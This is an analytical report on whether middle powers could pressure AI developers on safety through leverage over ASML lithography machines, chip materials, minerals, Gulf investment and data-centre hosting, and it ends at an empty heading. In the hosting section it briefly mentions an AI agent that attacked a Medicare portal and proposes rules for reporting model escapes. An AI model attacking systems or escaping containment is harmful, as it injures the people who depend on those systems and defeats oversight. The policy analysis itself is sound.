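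In June, Dutch ministers were already in Washington for a second round of talks on the bill (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). In November the government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also objected in public, but he reportedly asked ministers to handle the matter discreetly to avoid a backlash from Washington (Digi24, *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian report of a Politico story). White House officials told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea.

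In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. It had not yet become law. Under a late change, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* calls this "a small win for chip equipment makers". The Dutch may have helped bring about this change, but American toolmakers also had sales in China to protect.

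ASML was in a strong market position. It reported record sales for the third quarter of 2026 and expected demand to exceed its capacity in both 2027 and 2028. Yet reports of the Dutch response describe lobbying and public protest, with no threat to withhold machines.

### Does the Netherlands meet the three conditions?

Dylan's first condition is a chokepoint asset that the leading powers can't easily replace, and ASML's EUV machines comfortably meet it. ASML's position is less secure in immersion machines, which Nikon also makes, although ASML has about 90% of that market.

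The second condition, that the leading power loses more from a cut-off than the middle power does, is harder to judge. ASML's sales of 17 EUV machines brought in €4.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 35% of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A halt would also hurt ASML's suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU, which it paid €16 billion in 2024. The American loss would probably be larger in money, since so much of the big technology companies' spending on AI data centres depends on chips made with these machines. But the Dutch economy is much smaller, so its loss would do it more harm.

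The Netherlands does not meet the third condition, the ability to withstand escalation. Dylan compares a halt in EUV deliveries to mutually assured destruction, even before considering American financial or security measures. The United States would have little reason to retaliate against EUV production, however, because cutting off Cymer's light sources would prolong the shortage it wanted to end. It would more likely apply pressure through tariffs, ASML's other sales or defence, where the Netherlands has no comparable means of retaliation.

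The Dutch government also has to control ASML. It was surprised by how many machines the company sent to China in 2023, and one US official recalled that Wennink had blamed the government when the Americans complained. *The Limits of Leverage*, an essay by guywj, adds that in the longer term, founders may build their companies elsewhere if a state forces its leading firms to serve its foreign policy.

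All this evidence comes from Dutch resistance to American demands about China, and nobody in the talks was trying to make an AI developer more careful. The Netherlands signed a joint leaders' call on AI in September 2026, but its quarrel with Washington that autumn was over sales to China. Putting pressure on American developers over AI safety would be harder in one respect, because the Dutch would have to stop ASML from earning money, whereas resisting the American demands only required letting it go on doing so. But Washington might find a safety demand easier to meet. It regards slowing China's chip industry as a matter of national security, and it would give up much less by making its companies report accidents quickly. The talks therefore provide good evidence of how the Netherlands would fare under retaliation, but little evidence of what the United States would concede on safety.

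The Netherlands could also threaten to sell more to China. Ghori argues in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future* that even a hint of this would immediately shift the balance of leverage. He wrote after President Donald Trump threatened tariffs on countries, including the Netherlands, that opposed his plan to annex Greenland. A threat to sell more is more believable than the threat of a halt, because carrying it out would earn ASML money. But American law already applies to many of these machines, and the 2026 bill would extend its reach. The threat would also make little sense for a government worried about AI catastrophe, because selling more machines would give Chinese developers more computing power and American developers a stronger reason to hurry.

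The existing controls have worked fairly well at limiting China's production of advanced chips. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China makes only 1–2% as many as the American-led supply chain. This is the clearest case of export rules in a country without frontier AI developers slowing AI development in a country that has them, and it happened because the United States insisted on it.

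### How much a halt in deliveries would slow AI

A halt would stop new machines from reaching chip makers but leave the existing ones running. ASML makes around 70 EUV machines a year, and the 17 it sold in the third quarter of 2026 match that pace. Suppose that chip makers have received 300 machines in total and that each prints the same number of chips. If a factory takes six months to install a machine and start production, and a blank wafer takes another six months to become a working chip in a data centre, then data centres would start receiving fewer chips than they otherwise would a year after the halt.

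| Time since the halt | Machines supplying data centres if deliveries continue | Machines supplying data centres after the halt | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 300 | 300 | None |
| 2 years | 370 | 300 | 19% |
| 3 years | 440 | 300 | 32% |

The total number of chips falls by less than one might infer from the last column, because the 300 existing machines keep printing. If each produces one unit of chips a year, data centres receive 1,005 units over the three years with deliveries and 865 without them. After a three-year halt, the existing machines would need another five and a half months to make the missing 140 units.

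The length of the delay depends on how many machines are assumed to have been delivered already. It is a little over eight months with 200 machines and about four with 400. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. If those increases apply to EUV machines, a halt with 300 already delivered would cause a delay of about eight months instead of five and a half.

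The effect on AI developers might be smaller than this, because they can outbid phone and laptop makers for the remaining output. Chip makers can also get more out of the machines they have. ASML (2026) said in its second-quarter statement that its service and upgrade business had brought in €2.8 billion, €300 million more than it expected, because customers wanted higher productivity. But the newest machines are also the best, and developers want the newest chips, so counting machines could understate the loss.

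A halt that included servicing would affect all 300 machines. Immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help, according to the IO+ article on the Dutch rejection of the bill. EUV machines are more complicated, and ASML's engineers work alongside them in customers' factories. If ending servicing cut every machine's output by a fifth, the loss would equal the output of 60 machines, almost a full year's deliveries. But the factories would try to service the machines themselves. Participants in CEPA's discussion warned that ending servicing in China could let Chinese firms take the machines apart and copy them.

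If the Netherlands halted EUV exports, ASML would lose more than €16 billion in sales, at €4.1 billion a quarter, before data centres received fewer chips. The US government would have a year to retaliate or wait for a change of Dutch government.

If the Netherlands stopped exports of EUV machines, other countries would be hurt before the AI developers. Taiwan accounted for 32% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter, South Korea for 31%, China for 23% and the United States for 13%. China can't buy EUV machines, so the first firms to lose them would be TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and American chip makers such as Intel. Nvidia, which designs AI chips but doesn't manufacture them, would run short of chips later, and OpenAI later still. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea, which also have no frontier AI developers, would have good reason to object.

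### Taiwan, South Korea and Japan

Taiwan's leverage would work much faster. TSMC makes the advanced chips that Nvidia and others design, so if Taiwan stopped exporting them, the effects would reach data centres within weeks or months. But Taiwan is also the least able to use this leverage. Chatham House, in its review of how middle powers might secure their own place in AI, notes that TSMC has to contend with possible instability between China and Taiwan. Taiwan relies on the United States to help deter an invasion, so its government is unlikely to start a dispute with Washington over how OpenAI tests its models.

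Two of the three makers of fast memory are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American and couldn't quickly replace both if they stopped selling. A South Korean cut-off would therefore harm AI developers sooner than a Dutch halt would, but it would send customers to Micron and give the United States a company of its own to build up. South Korea also depends on the United States for its defence.

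Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other equipment that chip factories need, and Japan restricted exports of such equipment to China after the January 2023 talks. Like ASML, Tokyo Electron stands to lose from the MATCH Act, and it gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does. Japan's chip chemicals give it a separate source of influence.

Like the Netherlands and Germany, each of these countries can interrupt the production of AI chips. A War on the Rocks article on what deters an invasion of Taiwan describes the suppliers as individually insufficient and collectively necessary. A coalition would not need every member to stop deliveries, because a halt by one is enough to interrupt production. It would mainly help by spreading the harm from retaliation among its members and reducing the risk that Taiwan or South Korea would side with Washington against a Dutch halt.

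## Minerals and chip materials

Chip factories need a steady supply of metals, gases and chemicals, and far more countries produce these than produce anything comparable to ASML's lithography machines. The Democratic Republic of Congo mines almost three quarters of the world's cobalt, Indonesia produces about 60% of its nickel, and Qatar supplies roughly a third of its helium. But many mining countries send their minerals abroad for processing, which greatly reduces the leverage they get from their mines.

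### Ore and refining

Akimitsu compares control of each mineral at three stages. Reserves are the deposits that companies could profitably extract at current prices. Mining takes the ore out of the ground, and refining turns it into a material pure enough for industry. These are the leading countries at each stage, with refining shares for 2024 (2025 for copper) and the rest for 2025:

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining |
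|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | Chile 18% | Chile 23% | China 48% |
| Cobalt | Congo 50% | Congo 73% | China 79% |
| Rare earths | China 52% | China 69% | China 90% |
| Graphite | China 32% | China 78% | China 93% |

China has only 1.3% of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the metal, so Congo would have almost nowhere else to send its ore if China stopped buying. If Congo stopped selling, though, Chinese refiners could look for cobalt in other countries.

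Refiners recover gallium, a metal used in some chips, as a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. China produces 99% of the world's supply. According to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), a US Geological Survey summary, Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped production between 2013 and 2016. Akimitsu attributes this to cheaper Chinese gallium. New refineries still face this competition. The International Energy Agency finds that refining projects outside the leading country cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run.

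Some countries without frontier developers are strong in refining. China smelts 87% of the world's raw silicon, but Liu reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of the silicon for China. Five companies, all headquartered in Japan, Taiwan, Germany or South Korea, make 90% of silicon wafers. These countries have little of the ore, but they have leverage because very pure materials are hard to make.

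### China's rare-earth controls of 2025

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in motors, missiles and disk drives. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. Some carmakers cut or temporarily stopped production. In October China announced much wider rules resembling the American foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

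President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. He then met Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of October, and China suspended its new rare-earth export rules for a year. The United States cut its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to the Romanian report *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare* (Antena 3). It also reportedly delayed a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies (Clark Hill, *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls*, 2025).

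This is the strongest recent case of mineral pressure. The United States made concessions within about a month of the October rules, including one on its own technology controls. China has also kept the threat in place by suspending its rules for short periods instead of repealing them. In November 2026 it extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. A separate ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, but China still bars sales to the American military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

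The pressure had less effect on US restrictions on advanced AI hardware. After the truce, Trump still refused to let Nvidia sell its latest Blackwell chips to China. The United States was willing to lower tariffs in exchange for rare earths, but it valued its lead in AI chips more.

China has frontier AI developers, so its success shows that this approach can work, but not that a country without them could use it. China could risk a 100% tariff because it has an enormous home market and does not rely on the United States for its defence. A smaller country with the same control over refining would have faced the same tariff threat without those advantages.

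### Congo's cobalt

Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise prices, which had fallen to a nine-year low. In October it replaced the ban with quotas of 18,125 tonnes for the rest of the year and 96,600 tonnes a year for 2026 and 2027, according to Ewing's *Cobalt* (2026). The annual quota is about 42% of what Congo mined in 2025.

Most buyers of Congolese cobalt were Chinese refiners. Exports fell to 1,085 tonnes in the second quarter of 2025, according to SMM's *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026). Yet global refined cobalt output rose by 5% that year, according to the Cobalt Institute's *Cobalt Market Report 2025* (2026). Refiners used a half-processed product from Indonesia, cobalt recovered from old batteries, and stocks of finished metal that they dissolved and reused. Analysts quoted in Investing News Network's *Cobalt Market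 Forecast* (2026) said many traders had underestimated China's stocks.

Within the eight months of the ban, the refiners replaced enough Congolese cobalt to keep going, partly because Indonesia was already expanding its supply. Indonesia's supply in 2025 exceeded Congo's exports, and its share of mined cobalt rose from 11% to 14%. Congo's exports in the first half of 2026 were 59% below their 2024 peak, so it needed about 2.4 times the price per tonne to earn the same revenue. The price of cobalt hydroxide, its main cobalt export, more than quadrupled during 2025, so Congo probably came out ahead at first. But the price of cobalt sulphate, a refined form, fell by 60% between January and early November 2026. If hydroxide fell as far, Congo had lost its gain by the time it announced a second ban, which began on 30 November.

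The second ban may have more effect. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence, a market research firm, expects a shortage of 40,000 tonnes in 2027 and doubts that Indonesia can fill the gap. Indonesian producers also get three quarters of the sulphur they use for processing from the Middle East, where war has disrupted supplies. A buyer whose stocks are large enough to outlast one ban can still struggle with another soon afterwards.

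### Indonesia's nickel

Indonesia banned exports of unprocessed nickel ore to make foreign companies build smelters there. *Export Ban on Nickel and DVAR* (Kee and Xie, 2025) traces the policy to a 2009 mining law that gave companies five years to prepare. The government imposed the ban in 2014, relaxed it in 2017 and reimposed it in 2020. The Lowy Institute reports that production fell at first, and attributes the policy's eventual success to Indonesia having far larger nickel reserves than any other country.

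Chinese smelting companies were the main buyers of Indonesia's nickel ore. After Indonesia's ban on ore exports, they bought more from the Philippines but also moved much of their smelting to Indonesia, and they invested tens of billions of dollars there after 2020. By 2023 Indonesia's nickel exports were worth five times as much as before the ban, according to Phenomenal World (2023). The change took a little over a decade. Indonesia gained jobs and export income, but C4ADS (2025), a research group that investigates corporate ownership, finds that Chinese companies or shareholders control at least 75% of its refining capacity.

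Indonesia has had more trouble controlling prices. *Indonesia's nickel curbs struggle to convince markets* (Home, 2026) argues that gaining a dominant share was the easy part. When the government cut mining quotas in 2026, one of the biggest mines used up its allocation and stopped work in May, according to Investing News Network's *Nickel Prices Slip on Rumored Indonesia Quota Hike Despite Official Denial* (2026). World nickel supply still exceeded demand.

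Indonesia succeeded because the smelting companies could comply and profit from it. A demand about AI safety would be different, because a company that makes stainless steel or batteries cannot change how OpenAI tests its models. It could only ask its own government to pressure the developers.

### Japan's chip chemicals

In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers; photoresist for EUV machines; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film for displays. Exporters that could previously ship under general licences now needed permission for each contract. Japan cited security concerns, but the move followed South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

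South Korean chip makers drew on their stocks and tested other suppliers, while the government paid for domestic production. Japan also approved some shipments, and chip production continued. South Korean companies replaced much of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride within about a year. Photoresist was harder to replace because each factory tunes its process to a particular formula and spends months testing a new one. South Korean chemical makers gained business, and Japanese producers of hydrogen fluoride lost some of their best customers.

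Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed compensating the victims through a South Korean foundation. The proposal was close to what Japan had wanted. But it came almost four years after the restrictions began and followed a change of government, so the restrictions probably did little to bring it about.

Photoresist is still the best material for an outsider that wants to influence AI development. Japanese companies make most of the advanced types, and it spoils within months, so factories can't stockpile several years' supply. A complete halt in supply would affect chip makers much sooner than a halt in new lithography machines. But Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first, and Japan relies on the United States for its defence.

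### Why most minerals give little leverage over AI

AI chips contain very small amounts of most minerals. The United States used 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, out of about 900 tonnes produced worldwide, and paid about $15 million for its imports. Much of that gallium goes into radio, power and optical components rather than the main processors in AI data centres, which are made of silicon. China banned gallium exports to the United States until November 2025, yet American imports rose from 11 tonnes to 25 that year, and the average price rose by about 30%. Canada, Japan and Germany had been major suppliers before the ban, and some of what they sold was probably Chinese gallium or recycled scrap.

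At that price, ten years of American consumption, or 190 tonnes, would cost about $110 million. Buying it all at once would push up the price, because it is a fifth of annual world production, but the government could spread the purchases over several years. The IEA puts the net cost of stockpiling 11 high-risk materials at less than $900 million a year for all countries except the dominant supplier. That is less than 0.2% of what the big American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026.

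Buyers can also find new sources if they have time. Akimitsu cites a study estimating that existing bauxite and zinc plants could recover five times as much gallium as the world now produces. Companies would have to add equipment to those plants but would not need new mines.

Most minerals also have much larger uses outside AI. Batteries use most of the world's cobalt, and aircraft engines and similar products use about half of the cobalt consumed in the United States. Carmakers were among the first to suffer from China's rare-earth controls. In a shortage, AI companies could outbid these industries, because the mineral is a small part of the cost of a chip.

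This wide use makes a ban less effective at denying supply, but it can increase the pressure on a government. China's controls threatened carmakers, arms manufacturers and energy companies at once, which gave the United States more reason to negotiate than a chip shortage alone would have. A country without frontier developers would need similar leverage over the whole economy, and Congo's cobalt does not provide it.

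### Helium and neon

Helium is harder to stockpile than gallium. Chip factories use it to cool wafers and have few substitutes for it. Suppliers ship it as a very cold liquid that slowly warms and escapes, so a container keeps it for only weeks. Qatar extracts helium from natural gas and earns far more from the gas, so it could stop selling helium at little cost.

In 2026, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar ships its helium. The closure was a partial test of how a Qatari export ban would affect chip makers. The IEA lists helium among the markets the closure affected most. But ASML's record third quarter suggests that chip makers were still expanding, although machine sales are only an indirect measure of chip production. The United States produces more helium than Qatar, so a Qatari ban would hurt factories in South Korea and Taiwan before American ones.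 Qatar also hosts the largest American military base in the region and depends on American protection.

Neon is the main gas in the lasers of DUV machines, which print many of the layers even in advanced chips. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two companies there supplied about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped production within weeks. Prices soared, but the world's chip factories kept running because they used their stocks, recycled more gas and bought from new producers in China and South Korea. Many chip makers had prepared after prices rose when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

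### Supply agreements with the United States

The United States has been trying to secure supplies before any producer can withhold them. In October 2025 it agreed with Australia to invest in a gallium refinery in Western Australia with a planned output of 100 tonnes a year, five times what American industry uses. In December it launched Pax Silica, a political declaration on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to chips. Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign, and Qatar joined in January 2026.

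The United States also signed a partnership with Congo in December 2025 that gives American investors the first chance to bid on certain mineral projects, according to AP's *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for rechargeable batteries* (2026). An American-backed consortium is in talks to buy 40% of the Swiss mining company Glencore's Congolese mines, according to Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026).

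These agreements weaken a producer's leverage. New refineries reduce the harm an export ban would do, and American ownership of mines makes retaliation more likely. A government that has promised reliable supply would also damage its reputation with other investors by cutting it off. In return for the lost leverage, it gets money and perhaps some protection, which may be worth more than a threat it was unlikely to carry out.

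The agreements do not remove that leverage entirely. Congo suspended all cobalt exports within a year of signing its partnership with the United States. But the suspension is poor evidence that Congo would defy the United States in a dispute over AI, because its aim was to raise the price and the largest exporters of Congolese cobalt are Chinese companies.

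## Gulf money and data-centre hosting

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar deal with AI developers directly, whereas a country that sells cobalt or photoresist reaches them only through a chain of manufacturers. All three own shares in leading American developers and can refuse to invest more. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are also building data centres for American tenants, and can interfere with those buildings.

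### What the Gulf supplies and receives

American developers are short of electricity. Projects totalling about 2,300 gigawatts (GW) are waiting to join the US grid, and a new AI data centre can wait years for power, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power stations, the transmission lines and much of the demand together. In 2026 they finished financing a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that should deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027. They are also building a 1 GW gas plant specifically for data centres.

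The UAE has little spare electricity today. A 1 GW data centre at full load would use almost three times as much as all the country's existing data centres combined. The Gulf's advantage is that it can build power supply quickly, on cheap land, with money from oil and gas.

In return, the Gulf states get advanced chips, shares in the developers and use of their models. On 2 November 2026 ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42, an Emirati AI company. ADNOC will use OpenAI's models to plan drilling, analyse oil fields and manage logistics, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026, in Polish). A dispute with OpenAI could therefore disrupt the oil industry, which pays for the UAE's investments.

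### Stakes in three developers

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has the widest holdings. G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) lists the Gulf funds' holdings, and NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* gives the dates of MGX's deals.

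| Fund | State | Developer | Funding rounds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | UAE | Anthropic | $30 billion in February (co-led), $65 billion in May |
| MGX | UAE | OpenAI | $122 billion in March (co-led) |
| MGX | UAE | xAI | $20 billion in January |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Anthropic | $30 billion in February |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | xAI | $3 billion of the $20 billion in January |

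The sums are for whole funding rounds, except Humain's $3 billion. The Qatari fund also holds shares in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that by late November MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic, whose shares now trade on Nasdaq. The gain equals about 2% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, so MGX probably owns a low single-digit percentage of the company.

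Sheikh Tahnoon also controls G42, which is building the main Emirati data centre. Abu Dhabi could therefore coordinate its investments and its hosting through one man, whereas the Dutch government had trouble keeping track of ASML's shipments. But Abu Dhabi is less free to use the money politically than this suggests, because MGX's $49 billion fund includes money from institutions in Asia, Europe and North America, which expect a return and might not accept losses for the sake of AI safety.

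### What a shareholder can demand

An investor's influence depends partly on how much of a funding round it supplies, but a large share of a round can be a tiny share of the company. Humain provided 15% of xAI's January round and called itself a "significant minority shareholder", according to TAG24's *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then took over xAI, and Humain's holding became 0.24% of the combined company, according to haqqin.az's Russian-language report *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска*.

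MGX plans to spend around $10 billion a year, which is less than 5% of the $217 billion raised in the two Anthropic rounds and the OpenAI round. Its whole $49 billion fund is only 12% of the $416.6 billion that AI companies had raised in 2026 by the time the fund closed.

Money is also easy to replace, so withdrawing it harms a developer less than the amount withdrawn. If a Gulf fund had pulled out of Anthropic's $65 billion round, and Anthropic had needed to accept a 2% lower valuation to attract other investors, it would have given up an extra 0.14% of its shares, worth about $1.3 billion. Any safety demand that cost the company more than that would have failed. Delaying an important model by a few months could easily cost more, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion.

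Voting rights add little to an investor's influence at Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the company's prospectus, reports that the seven founders share control of a special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Ordinary shareholders together have the other 49.9%, so an investor with 3% of the ordinary shares would have about 1.5% of the votes.

A seat on Anthropic's board would give a Gulf fund earlier information and a chance to argue for caution. But the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, elects most of the directors, who could outvote the fund's representative. The trust's purpose includes protecting people affected by the company's conduct, so a Gulf director who asked for more safety testing might find allies in the trust, but would have to rely on persuasion, with little leverage.

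An investor's best source of influence is the promise of money in the next round, because a developer that expects to need more has reason to keep its investors happy. One possible advantage of MGX's stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI is that it could ask all three rivals for the same precaution at once, so that none would have to fear losing ground to the other two. But Google, Meta and the Chinese developers would remain outside the arrangement.

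### Amodei's memo of July 2025

In a leaked message to staff on 20 July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more. "Without it, it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier," he wrote (Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). He acknowledged that accepting the money would enrich "dictators".

Anthropic had earlier refused Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar, and Amodei had argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives (The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*). The prospect of Gulf money therefore changed a developer's decision on a matter of principle. But Amodei was defending an unpopular choice to his own employees, so he had reason to stress how badly the company needed the money. The change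 also helped Anthropic build faster. A Gulf state that wanted developers to slow down would have had to withhold the money, and rivals with fewer scruples could have taken it instead.

Anthropic now depends much less on Gulf money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, reports that the company has raised $141 billion in total and has $131 billion on hand. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. It still needs outside money, because its commitments to buy computing power come to roughly $800 billion, six times what it has on hand, but it can now sell shares to the public. A threat by Gulf investors to stay out of the next funding round might have worried Anthropic's board in July 2025, but it would have much less effect sixteen months later.

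### Planned and finished data centres

Stargate UAE is a 1 GW data-centre cluster and the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a plan for up to 5 GW of data centres on about 26 square kilometres near Abu Dhabi. G42 is building the cluster, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle will operate it. In January 2026 Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, put the cluster's cost at more than $30 billion, about 50% above the spring 2025 estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

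Humain is Saudi Arabia's state AI company. Since 1 November 2026, the kingdom's Public Investment Fund has owned 51% of it and the oil company Saudi Aramco 49%, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. Humain's announced plans are far larger than its current projects.

| Project | Plan | Progress by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE-US AI Campus | 5 GW | Nothing beyond the first phase has left the drawing board |
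| Stargate UAE (first phase) | 1 GW | First 0.2 GW almost finished in October |
| Humain, all sites | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | Nvidia order of up to 0.084 GW, with first deliveries due in late 2026 |
| Oxagon, a Humain site on the Red Sea | 0.36 GW in its first phase | 0.1 GW under construction |
| Humain and xAI | 0.5 GW | Announced in November 2025 |

Humain needs tenants to pay for these plans. Nebius, a company that rents out computing power, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to half of the 0.1 GW under construction at Oxagon, starting in late 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain wants to sign customers first, then use their contracts to attract outside investors. If Humain interfered with one tenant's work, it would frighten its other tenants and its lenders.

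### American conditions on the chips

Gulf data centres run on American chips, which need export approval from Washington. Under a preliminary deal in May 2025, the UAE could have imported 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About 100,000 would have gone to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Silicon UK's *UAE 'Stargate' Data Centre To Begin Operation 2026*. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States (The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*).

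The United States has approved chip sales to Gulf companies in smaller amounts. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years, according to Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*, so the approval covers less than a tenth of its plan. Washington can set conditions each time it approves another batch.

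The United States has had more leverage than the UAE and has used it. It withheld something the UAE could not buy elsewhere in comparable quality, asked for a concession the UAE could accept, and got it. The known conditions protect America's lead over China and bring money into American data centres, but they do not require developers to test their models more carefully.

### What a host can do to a site

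A host government has four options:

- **Switch it off.** State-backed companies supply the power, so Abu Dhabi could stop the site within hours. G42 is leading construction, so much of the money tied up in an idle site would probably be Emirati.
- **Seize it.** The government would get the chips but lose American spare parts, software updates and future deliveries. If it also took a copy of a model, it would have created a new security risk.
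- **Inspect it.** Officials could measure how much power the site uses and how much data leaves the building, but they would need the developer's cooperation to learn what a model was being trained to do.
- **Refuse it.** Before construction the host has little to lose, but a developer that the UAE turns away can go to Saudi Arabia, which is competing for the same tenants.

A host government usually gains bargaining power over a foreign mining company once the company has spent its money on a mine it can't take away. At Stargate UAE, by contrast, the host has probably paid for more of the building than the tenant has, and the tenant can move its work.

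Inspection is the most useful of these powers for safety. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that much of the near-term risk of AI-run cyber attacks comes from how companies deploy and contain their models. A host country could make operators record all traffic leaving the site and report any model's escape within 48 hours. If the agent that attacked the Medicare portal had been running in Abu Dhabi, these rules might have revealed the attack within days. The developer could still run its riskiest experiments in another country, so the rules would protect others only from what happened at that site.

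### How much computing power the Gulf hosts

Woodward and Rogoyski put the American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier models at about 90%, which leaves roughly 10% for every other country. The Gulf's share of OpenAI's computing power depends on OpenAI's worldwide total. These are the shares for four possible totals, each including the Gulf site:

| OpenAI's total | First 0.2 GW of Stargate UAE | Full 1 GW |
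|---|---|---|
| 2 GW | 10% | 50% |
| 5 GW | 4% | 20% |
| 10 GW | 2% | 10% |
| 20 GW | 1% | 5% |

The share was probably below 5% at the end of 2026, even if the first section was running. Planned spending gives a rough idea of the later share. OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion for Stargate sites in the United States, compared with $30 billion in Abu Dhabi. If a gigawatt costs the same in both places, Stargate UAE would provide about 6% of the programme's capacity. OpenAI would get less than that, because Emirati ministries and companies will use some of the site.

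A developer can move a model quickly. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. If each takes one byte, a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy them all in under 40 minutes. Finding spare chips takes longer. If OpenAI had 5 GW and was adding another 5 GW a year, its normal growth would replace the first 0.2 GW in about two weeks and the full 1 GW in about ten weeks. A developer that had just started a large training run in Abu Dhabi would lose more time, but it could lose less by saving copies of its progress elsewhere.

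### The war of 2026

In the war that began in February, Iran retaliated for American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at neighbours that host American forces. In March its attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. Customers who depend on a local data centre can therefore suffer for months after a sudden outage, even if a frontier developer could have moved its work in weeks.

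Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in April, in a video with a map of the site. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. An executive at a state AI company told El Colombiano, in *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, that work at the Stargate site "never stopped", though he had an interest in reassuring investors.

The war has had more effect on the rest of the campus. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them, and four of them expected a network of smaller sites across the country. Officials were considering underground buildings and air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Each extra site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power, so the UAE would lose some of its advantage in speed and cost.

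Spreading out the chips would also weaken the UAE as a host. Large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so small sites are better suited to running finished models for customers. If that becomes their main use, the UAE will have little influence over what developers train. Saudi Arabia faces similar dangers. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), and the kingdom postponed its main investment conference until 2027.

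### Could a Gulf state defy Washington?

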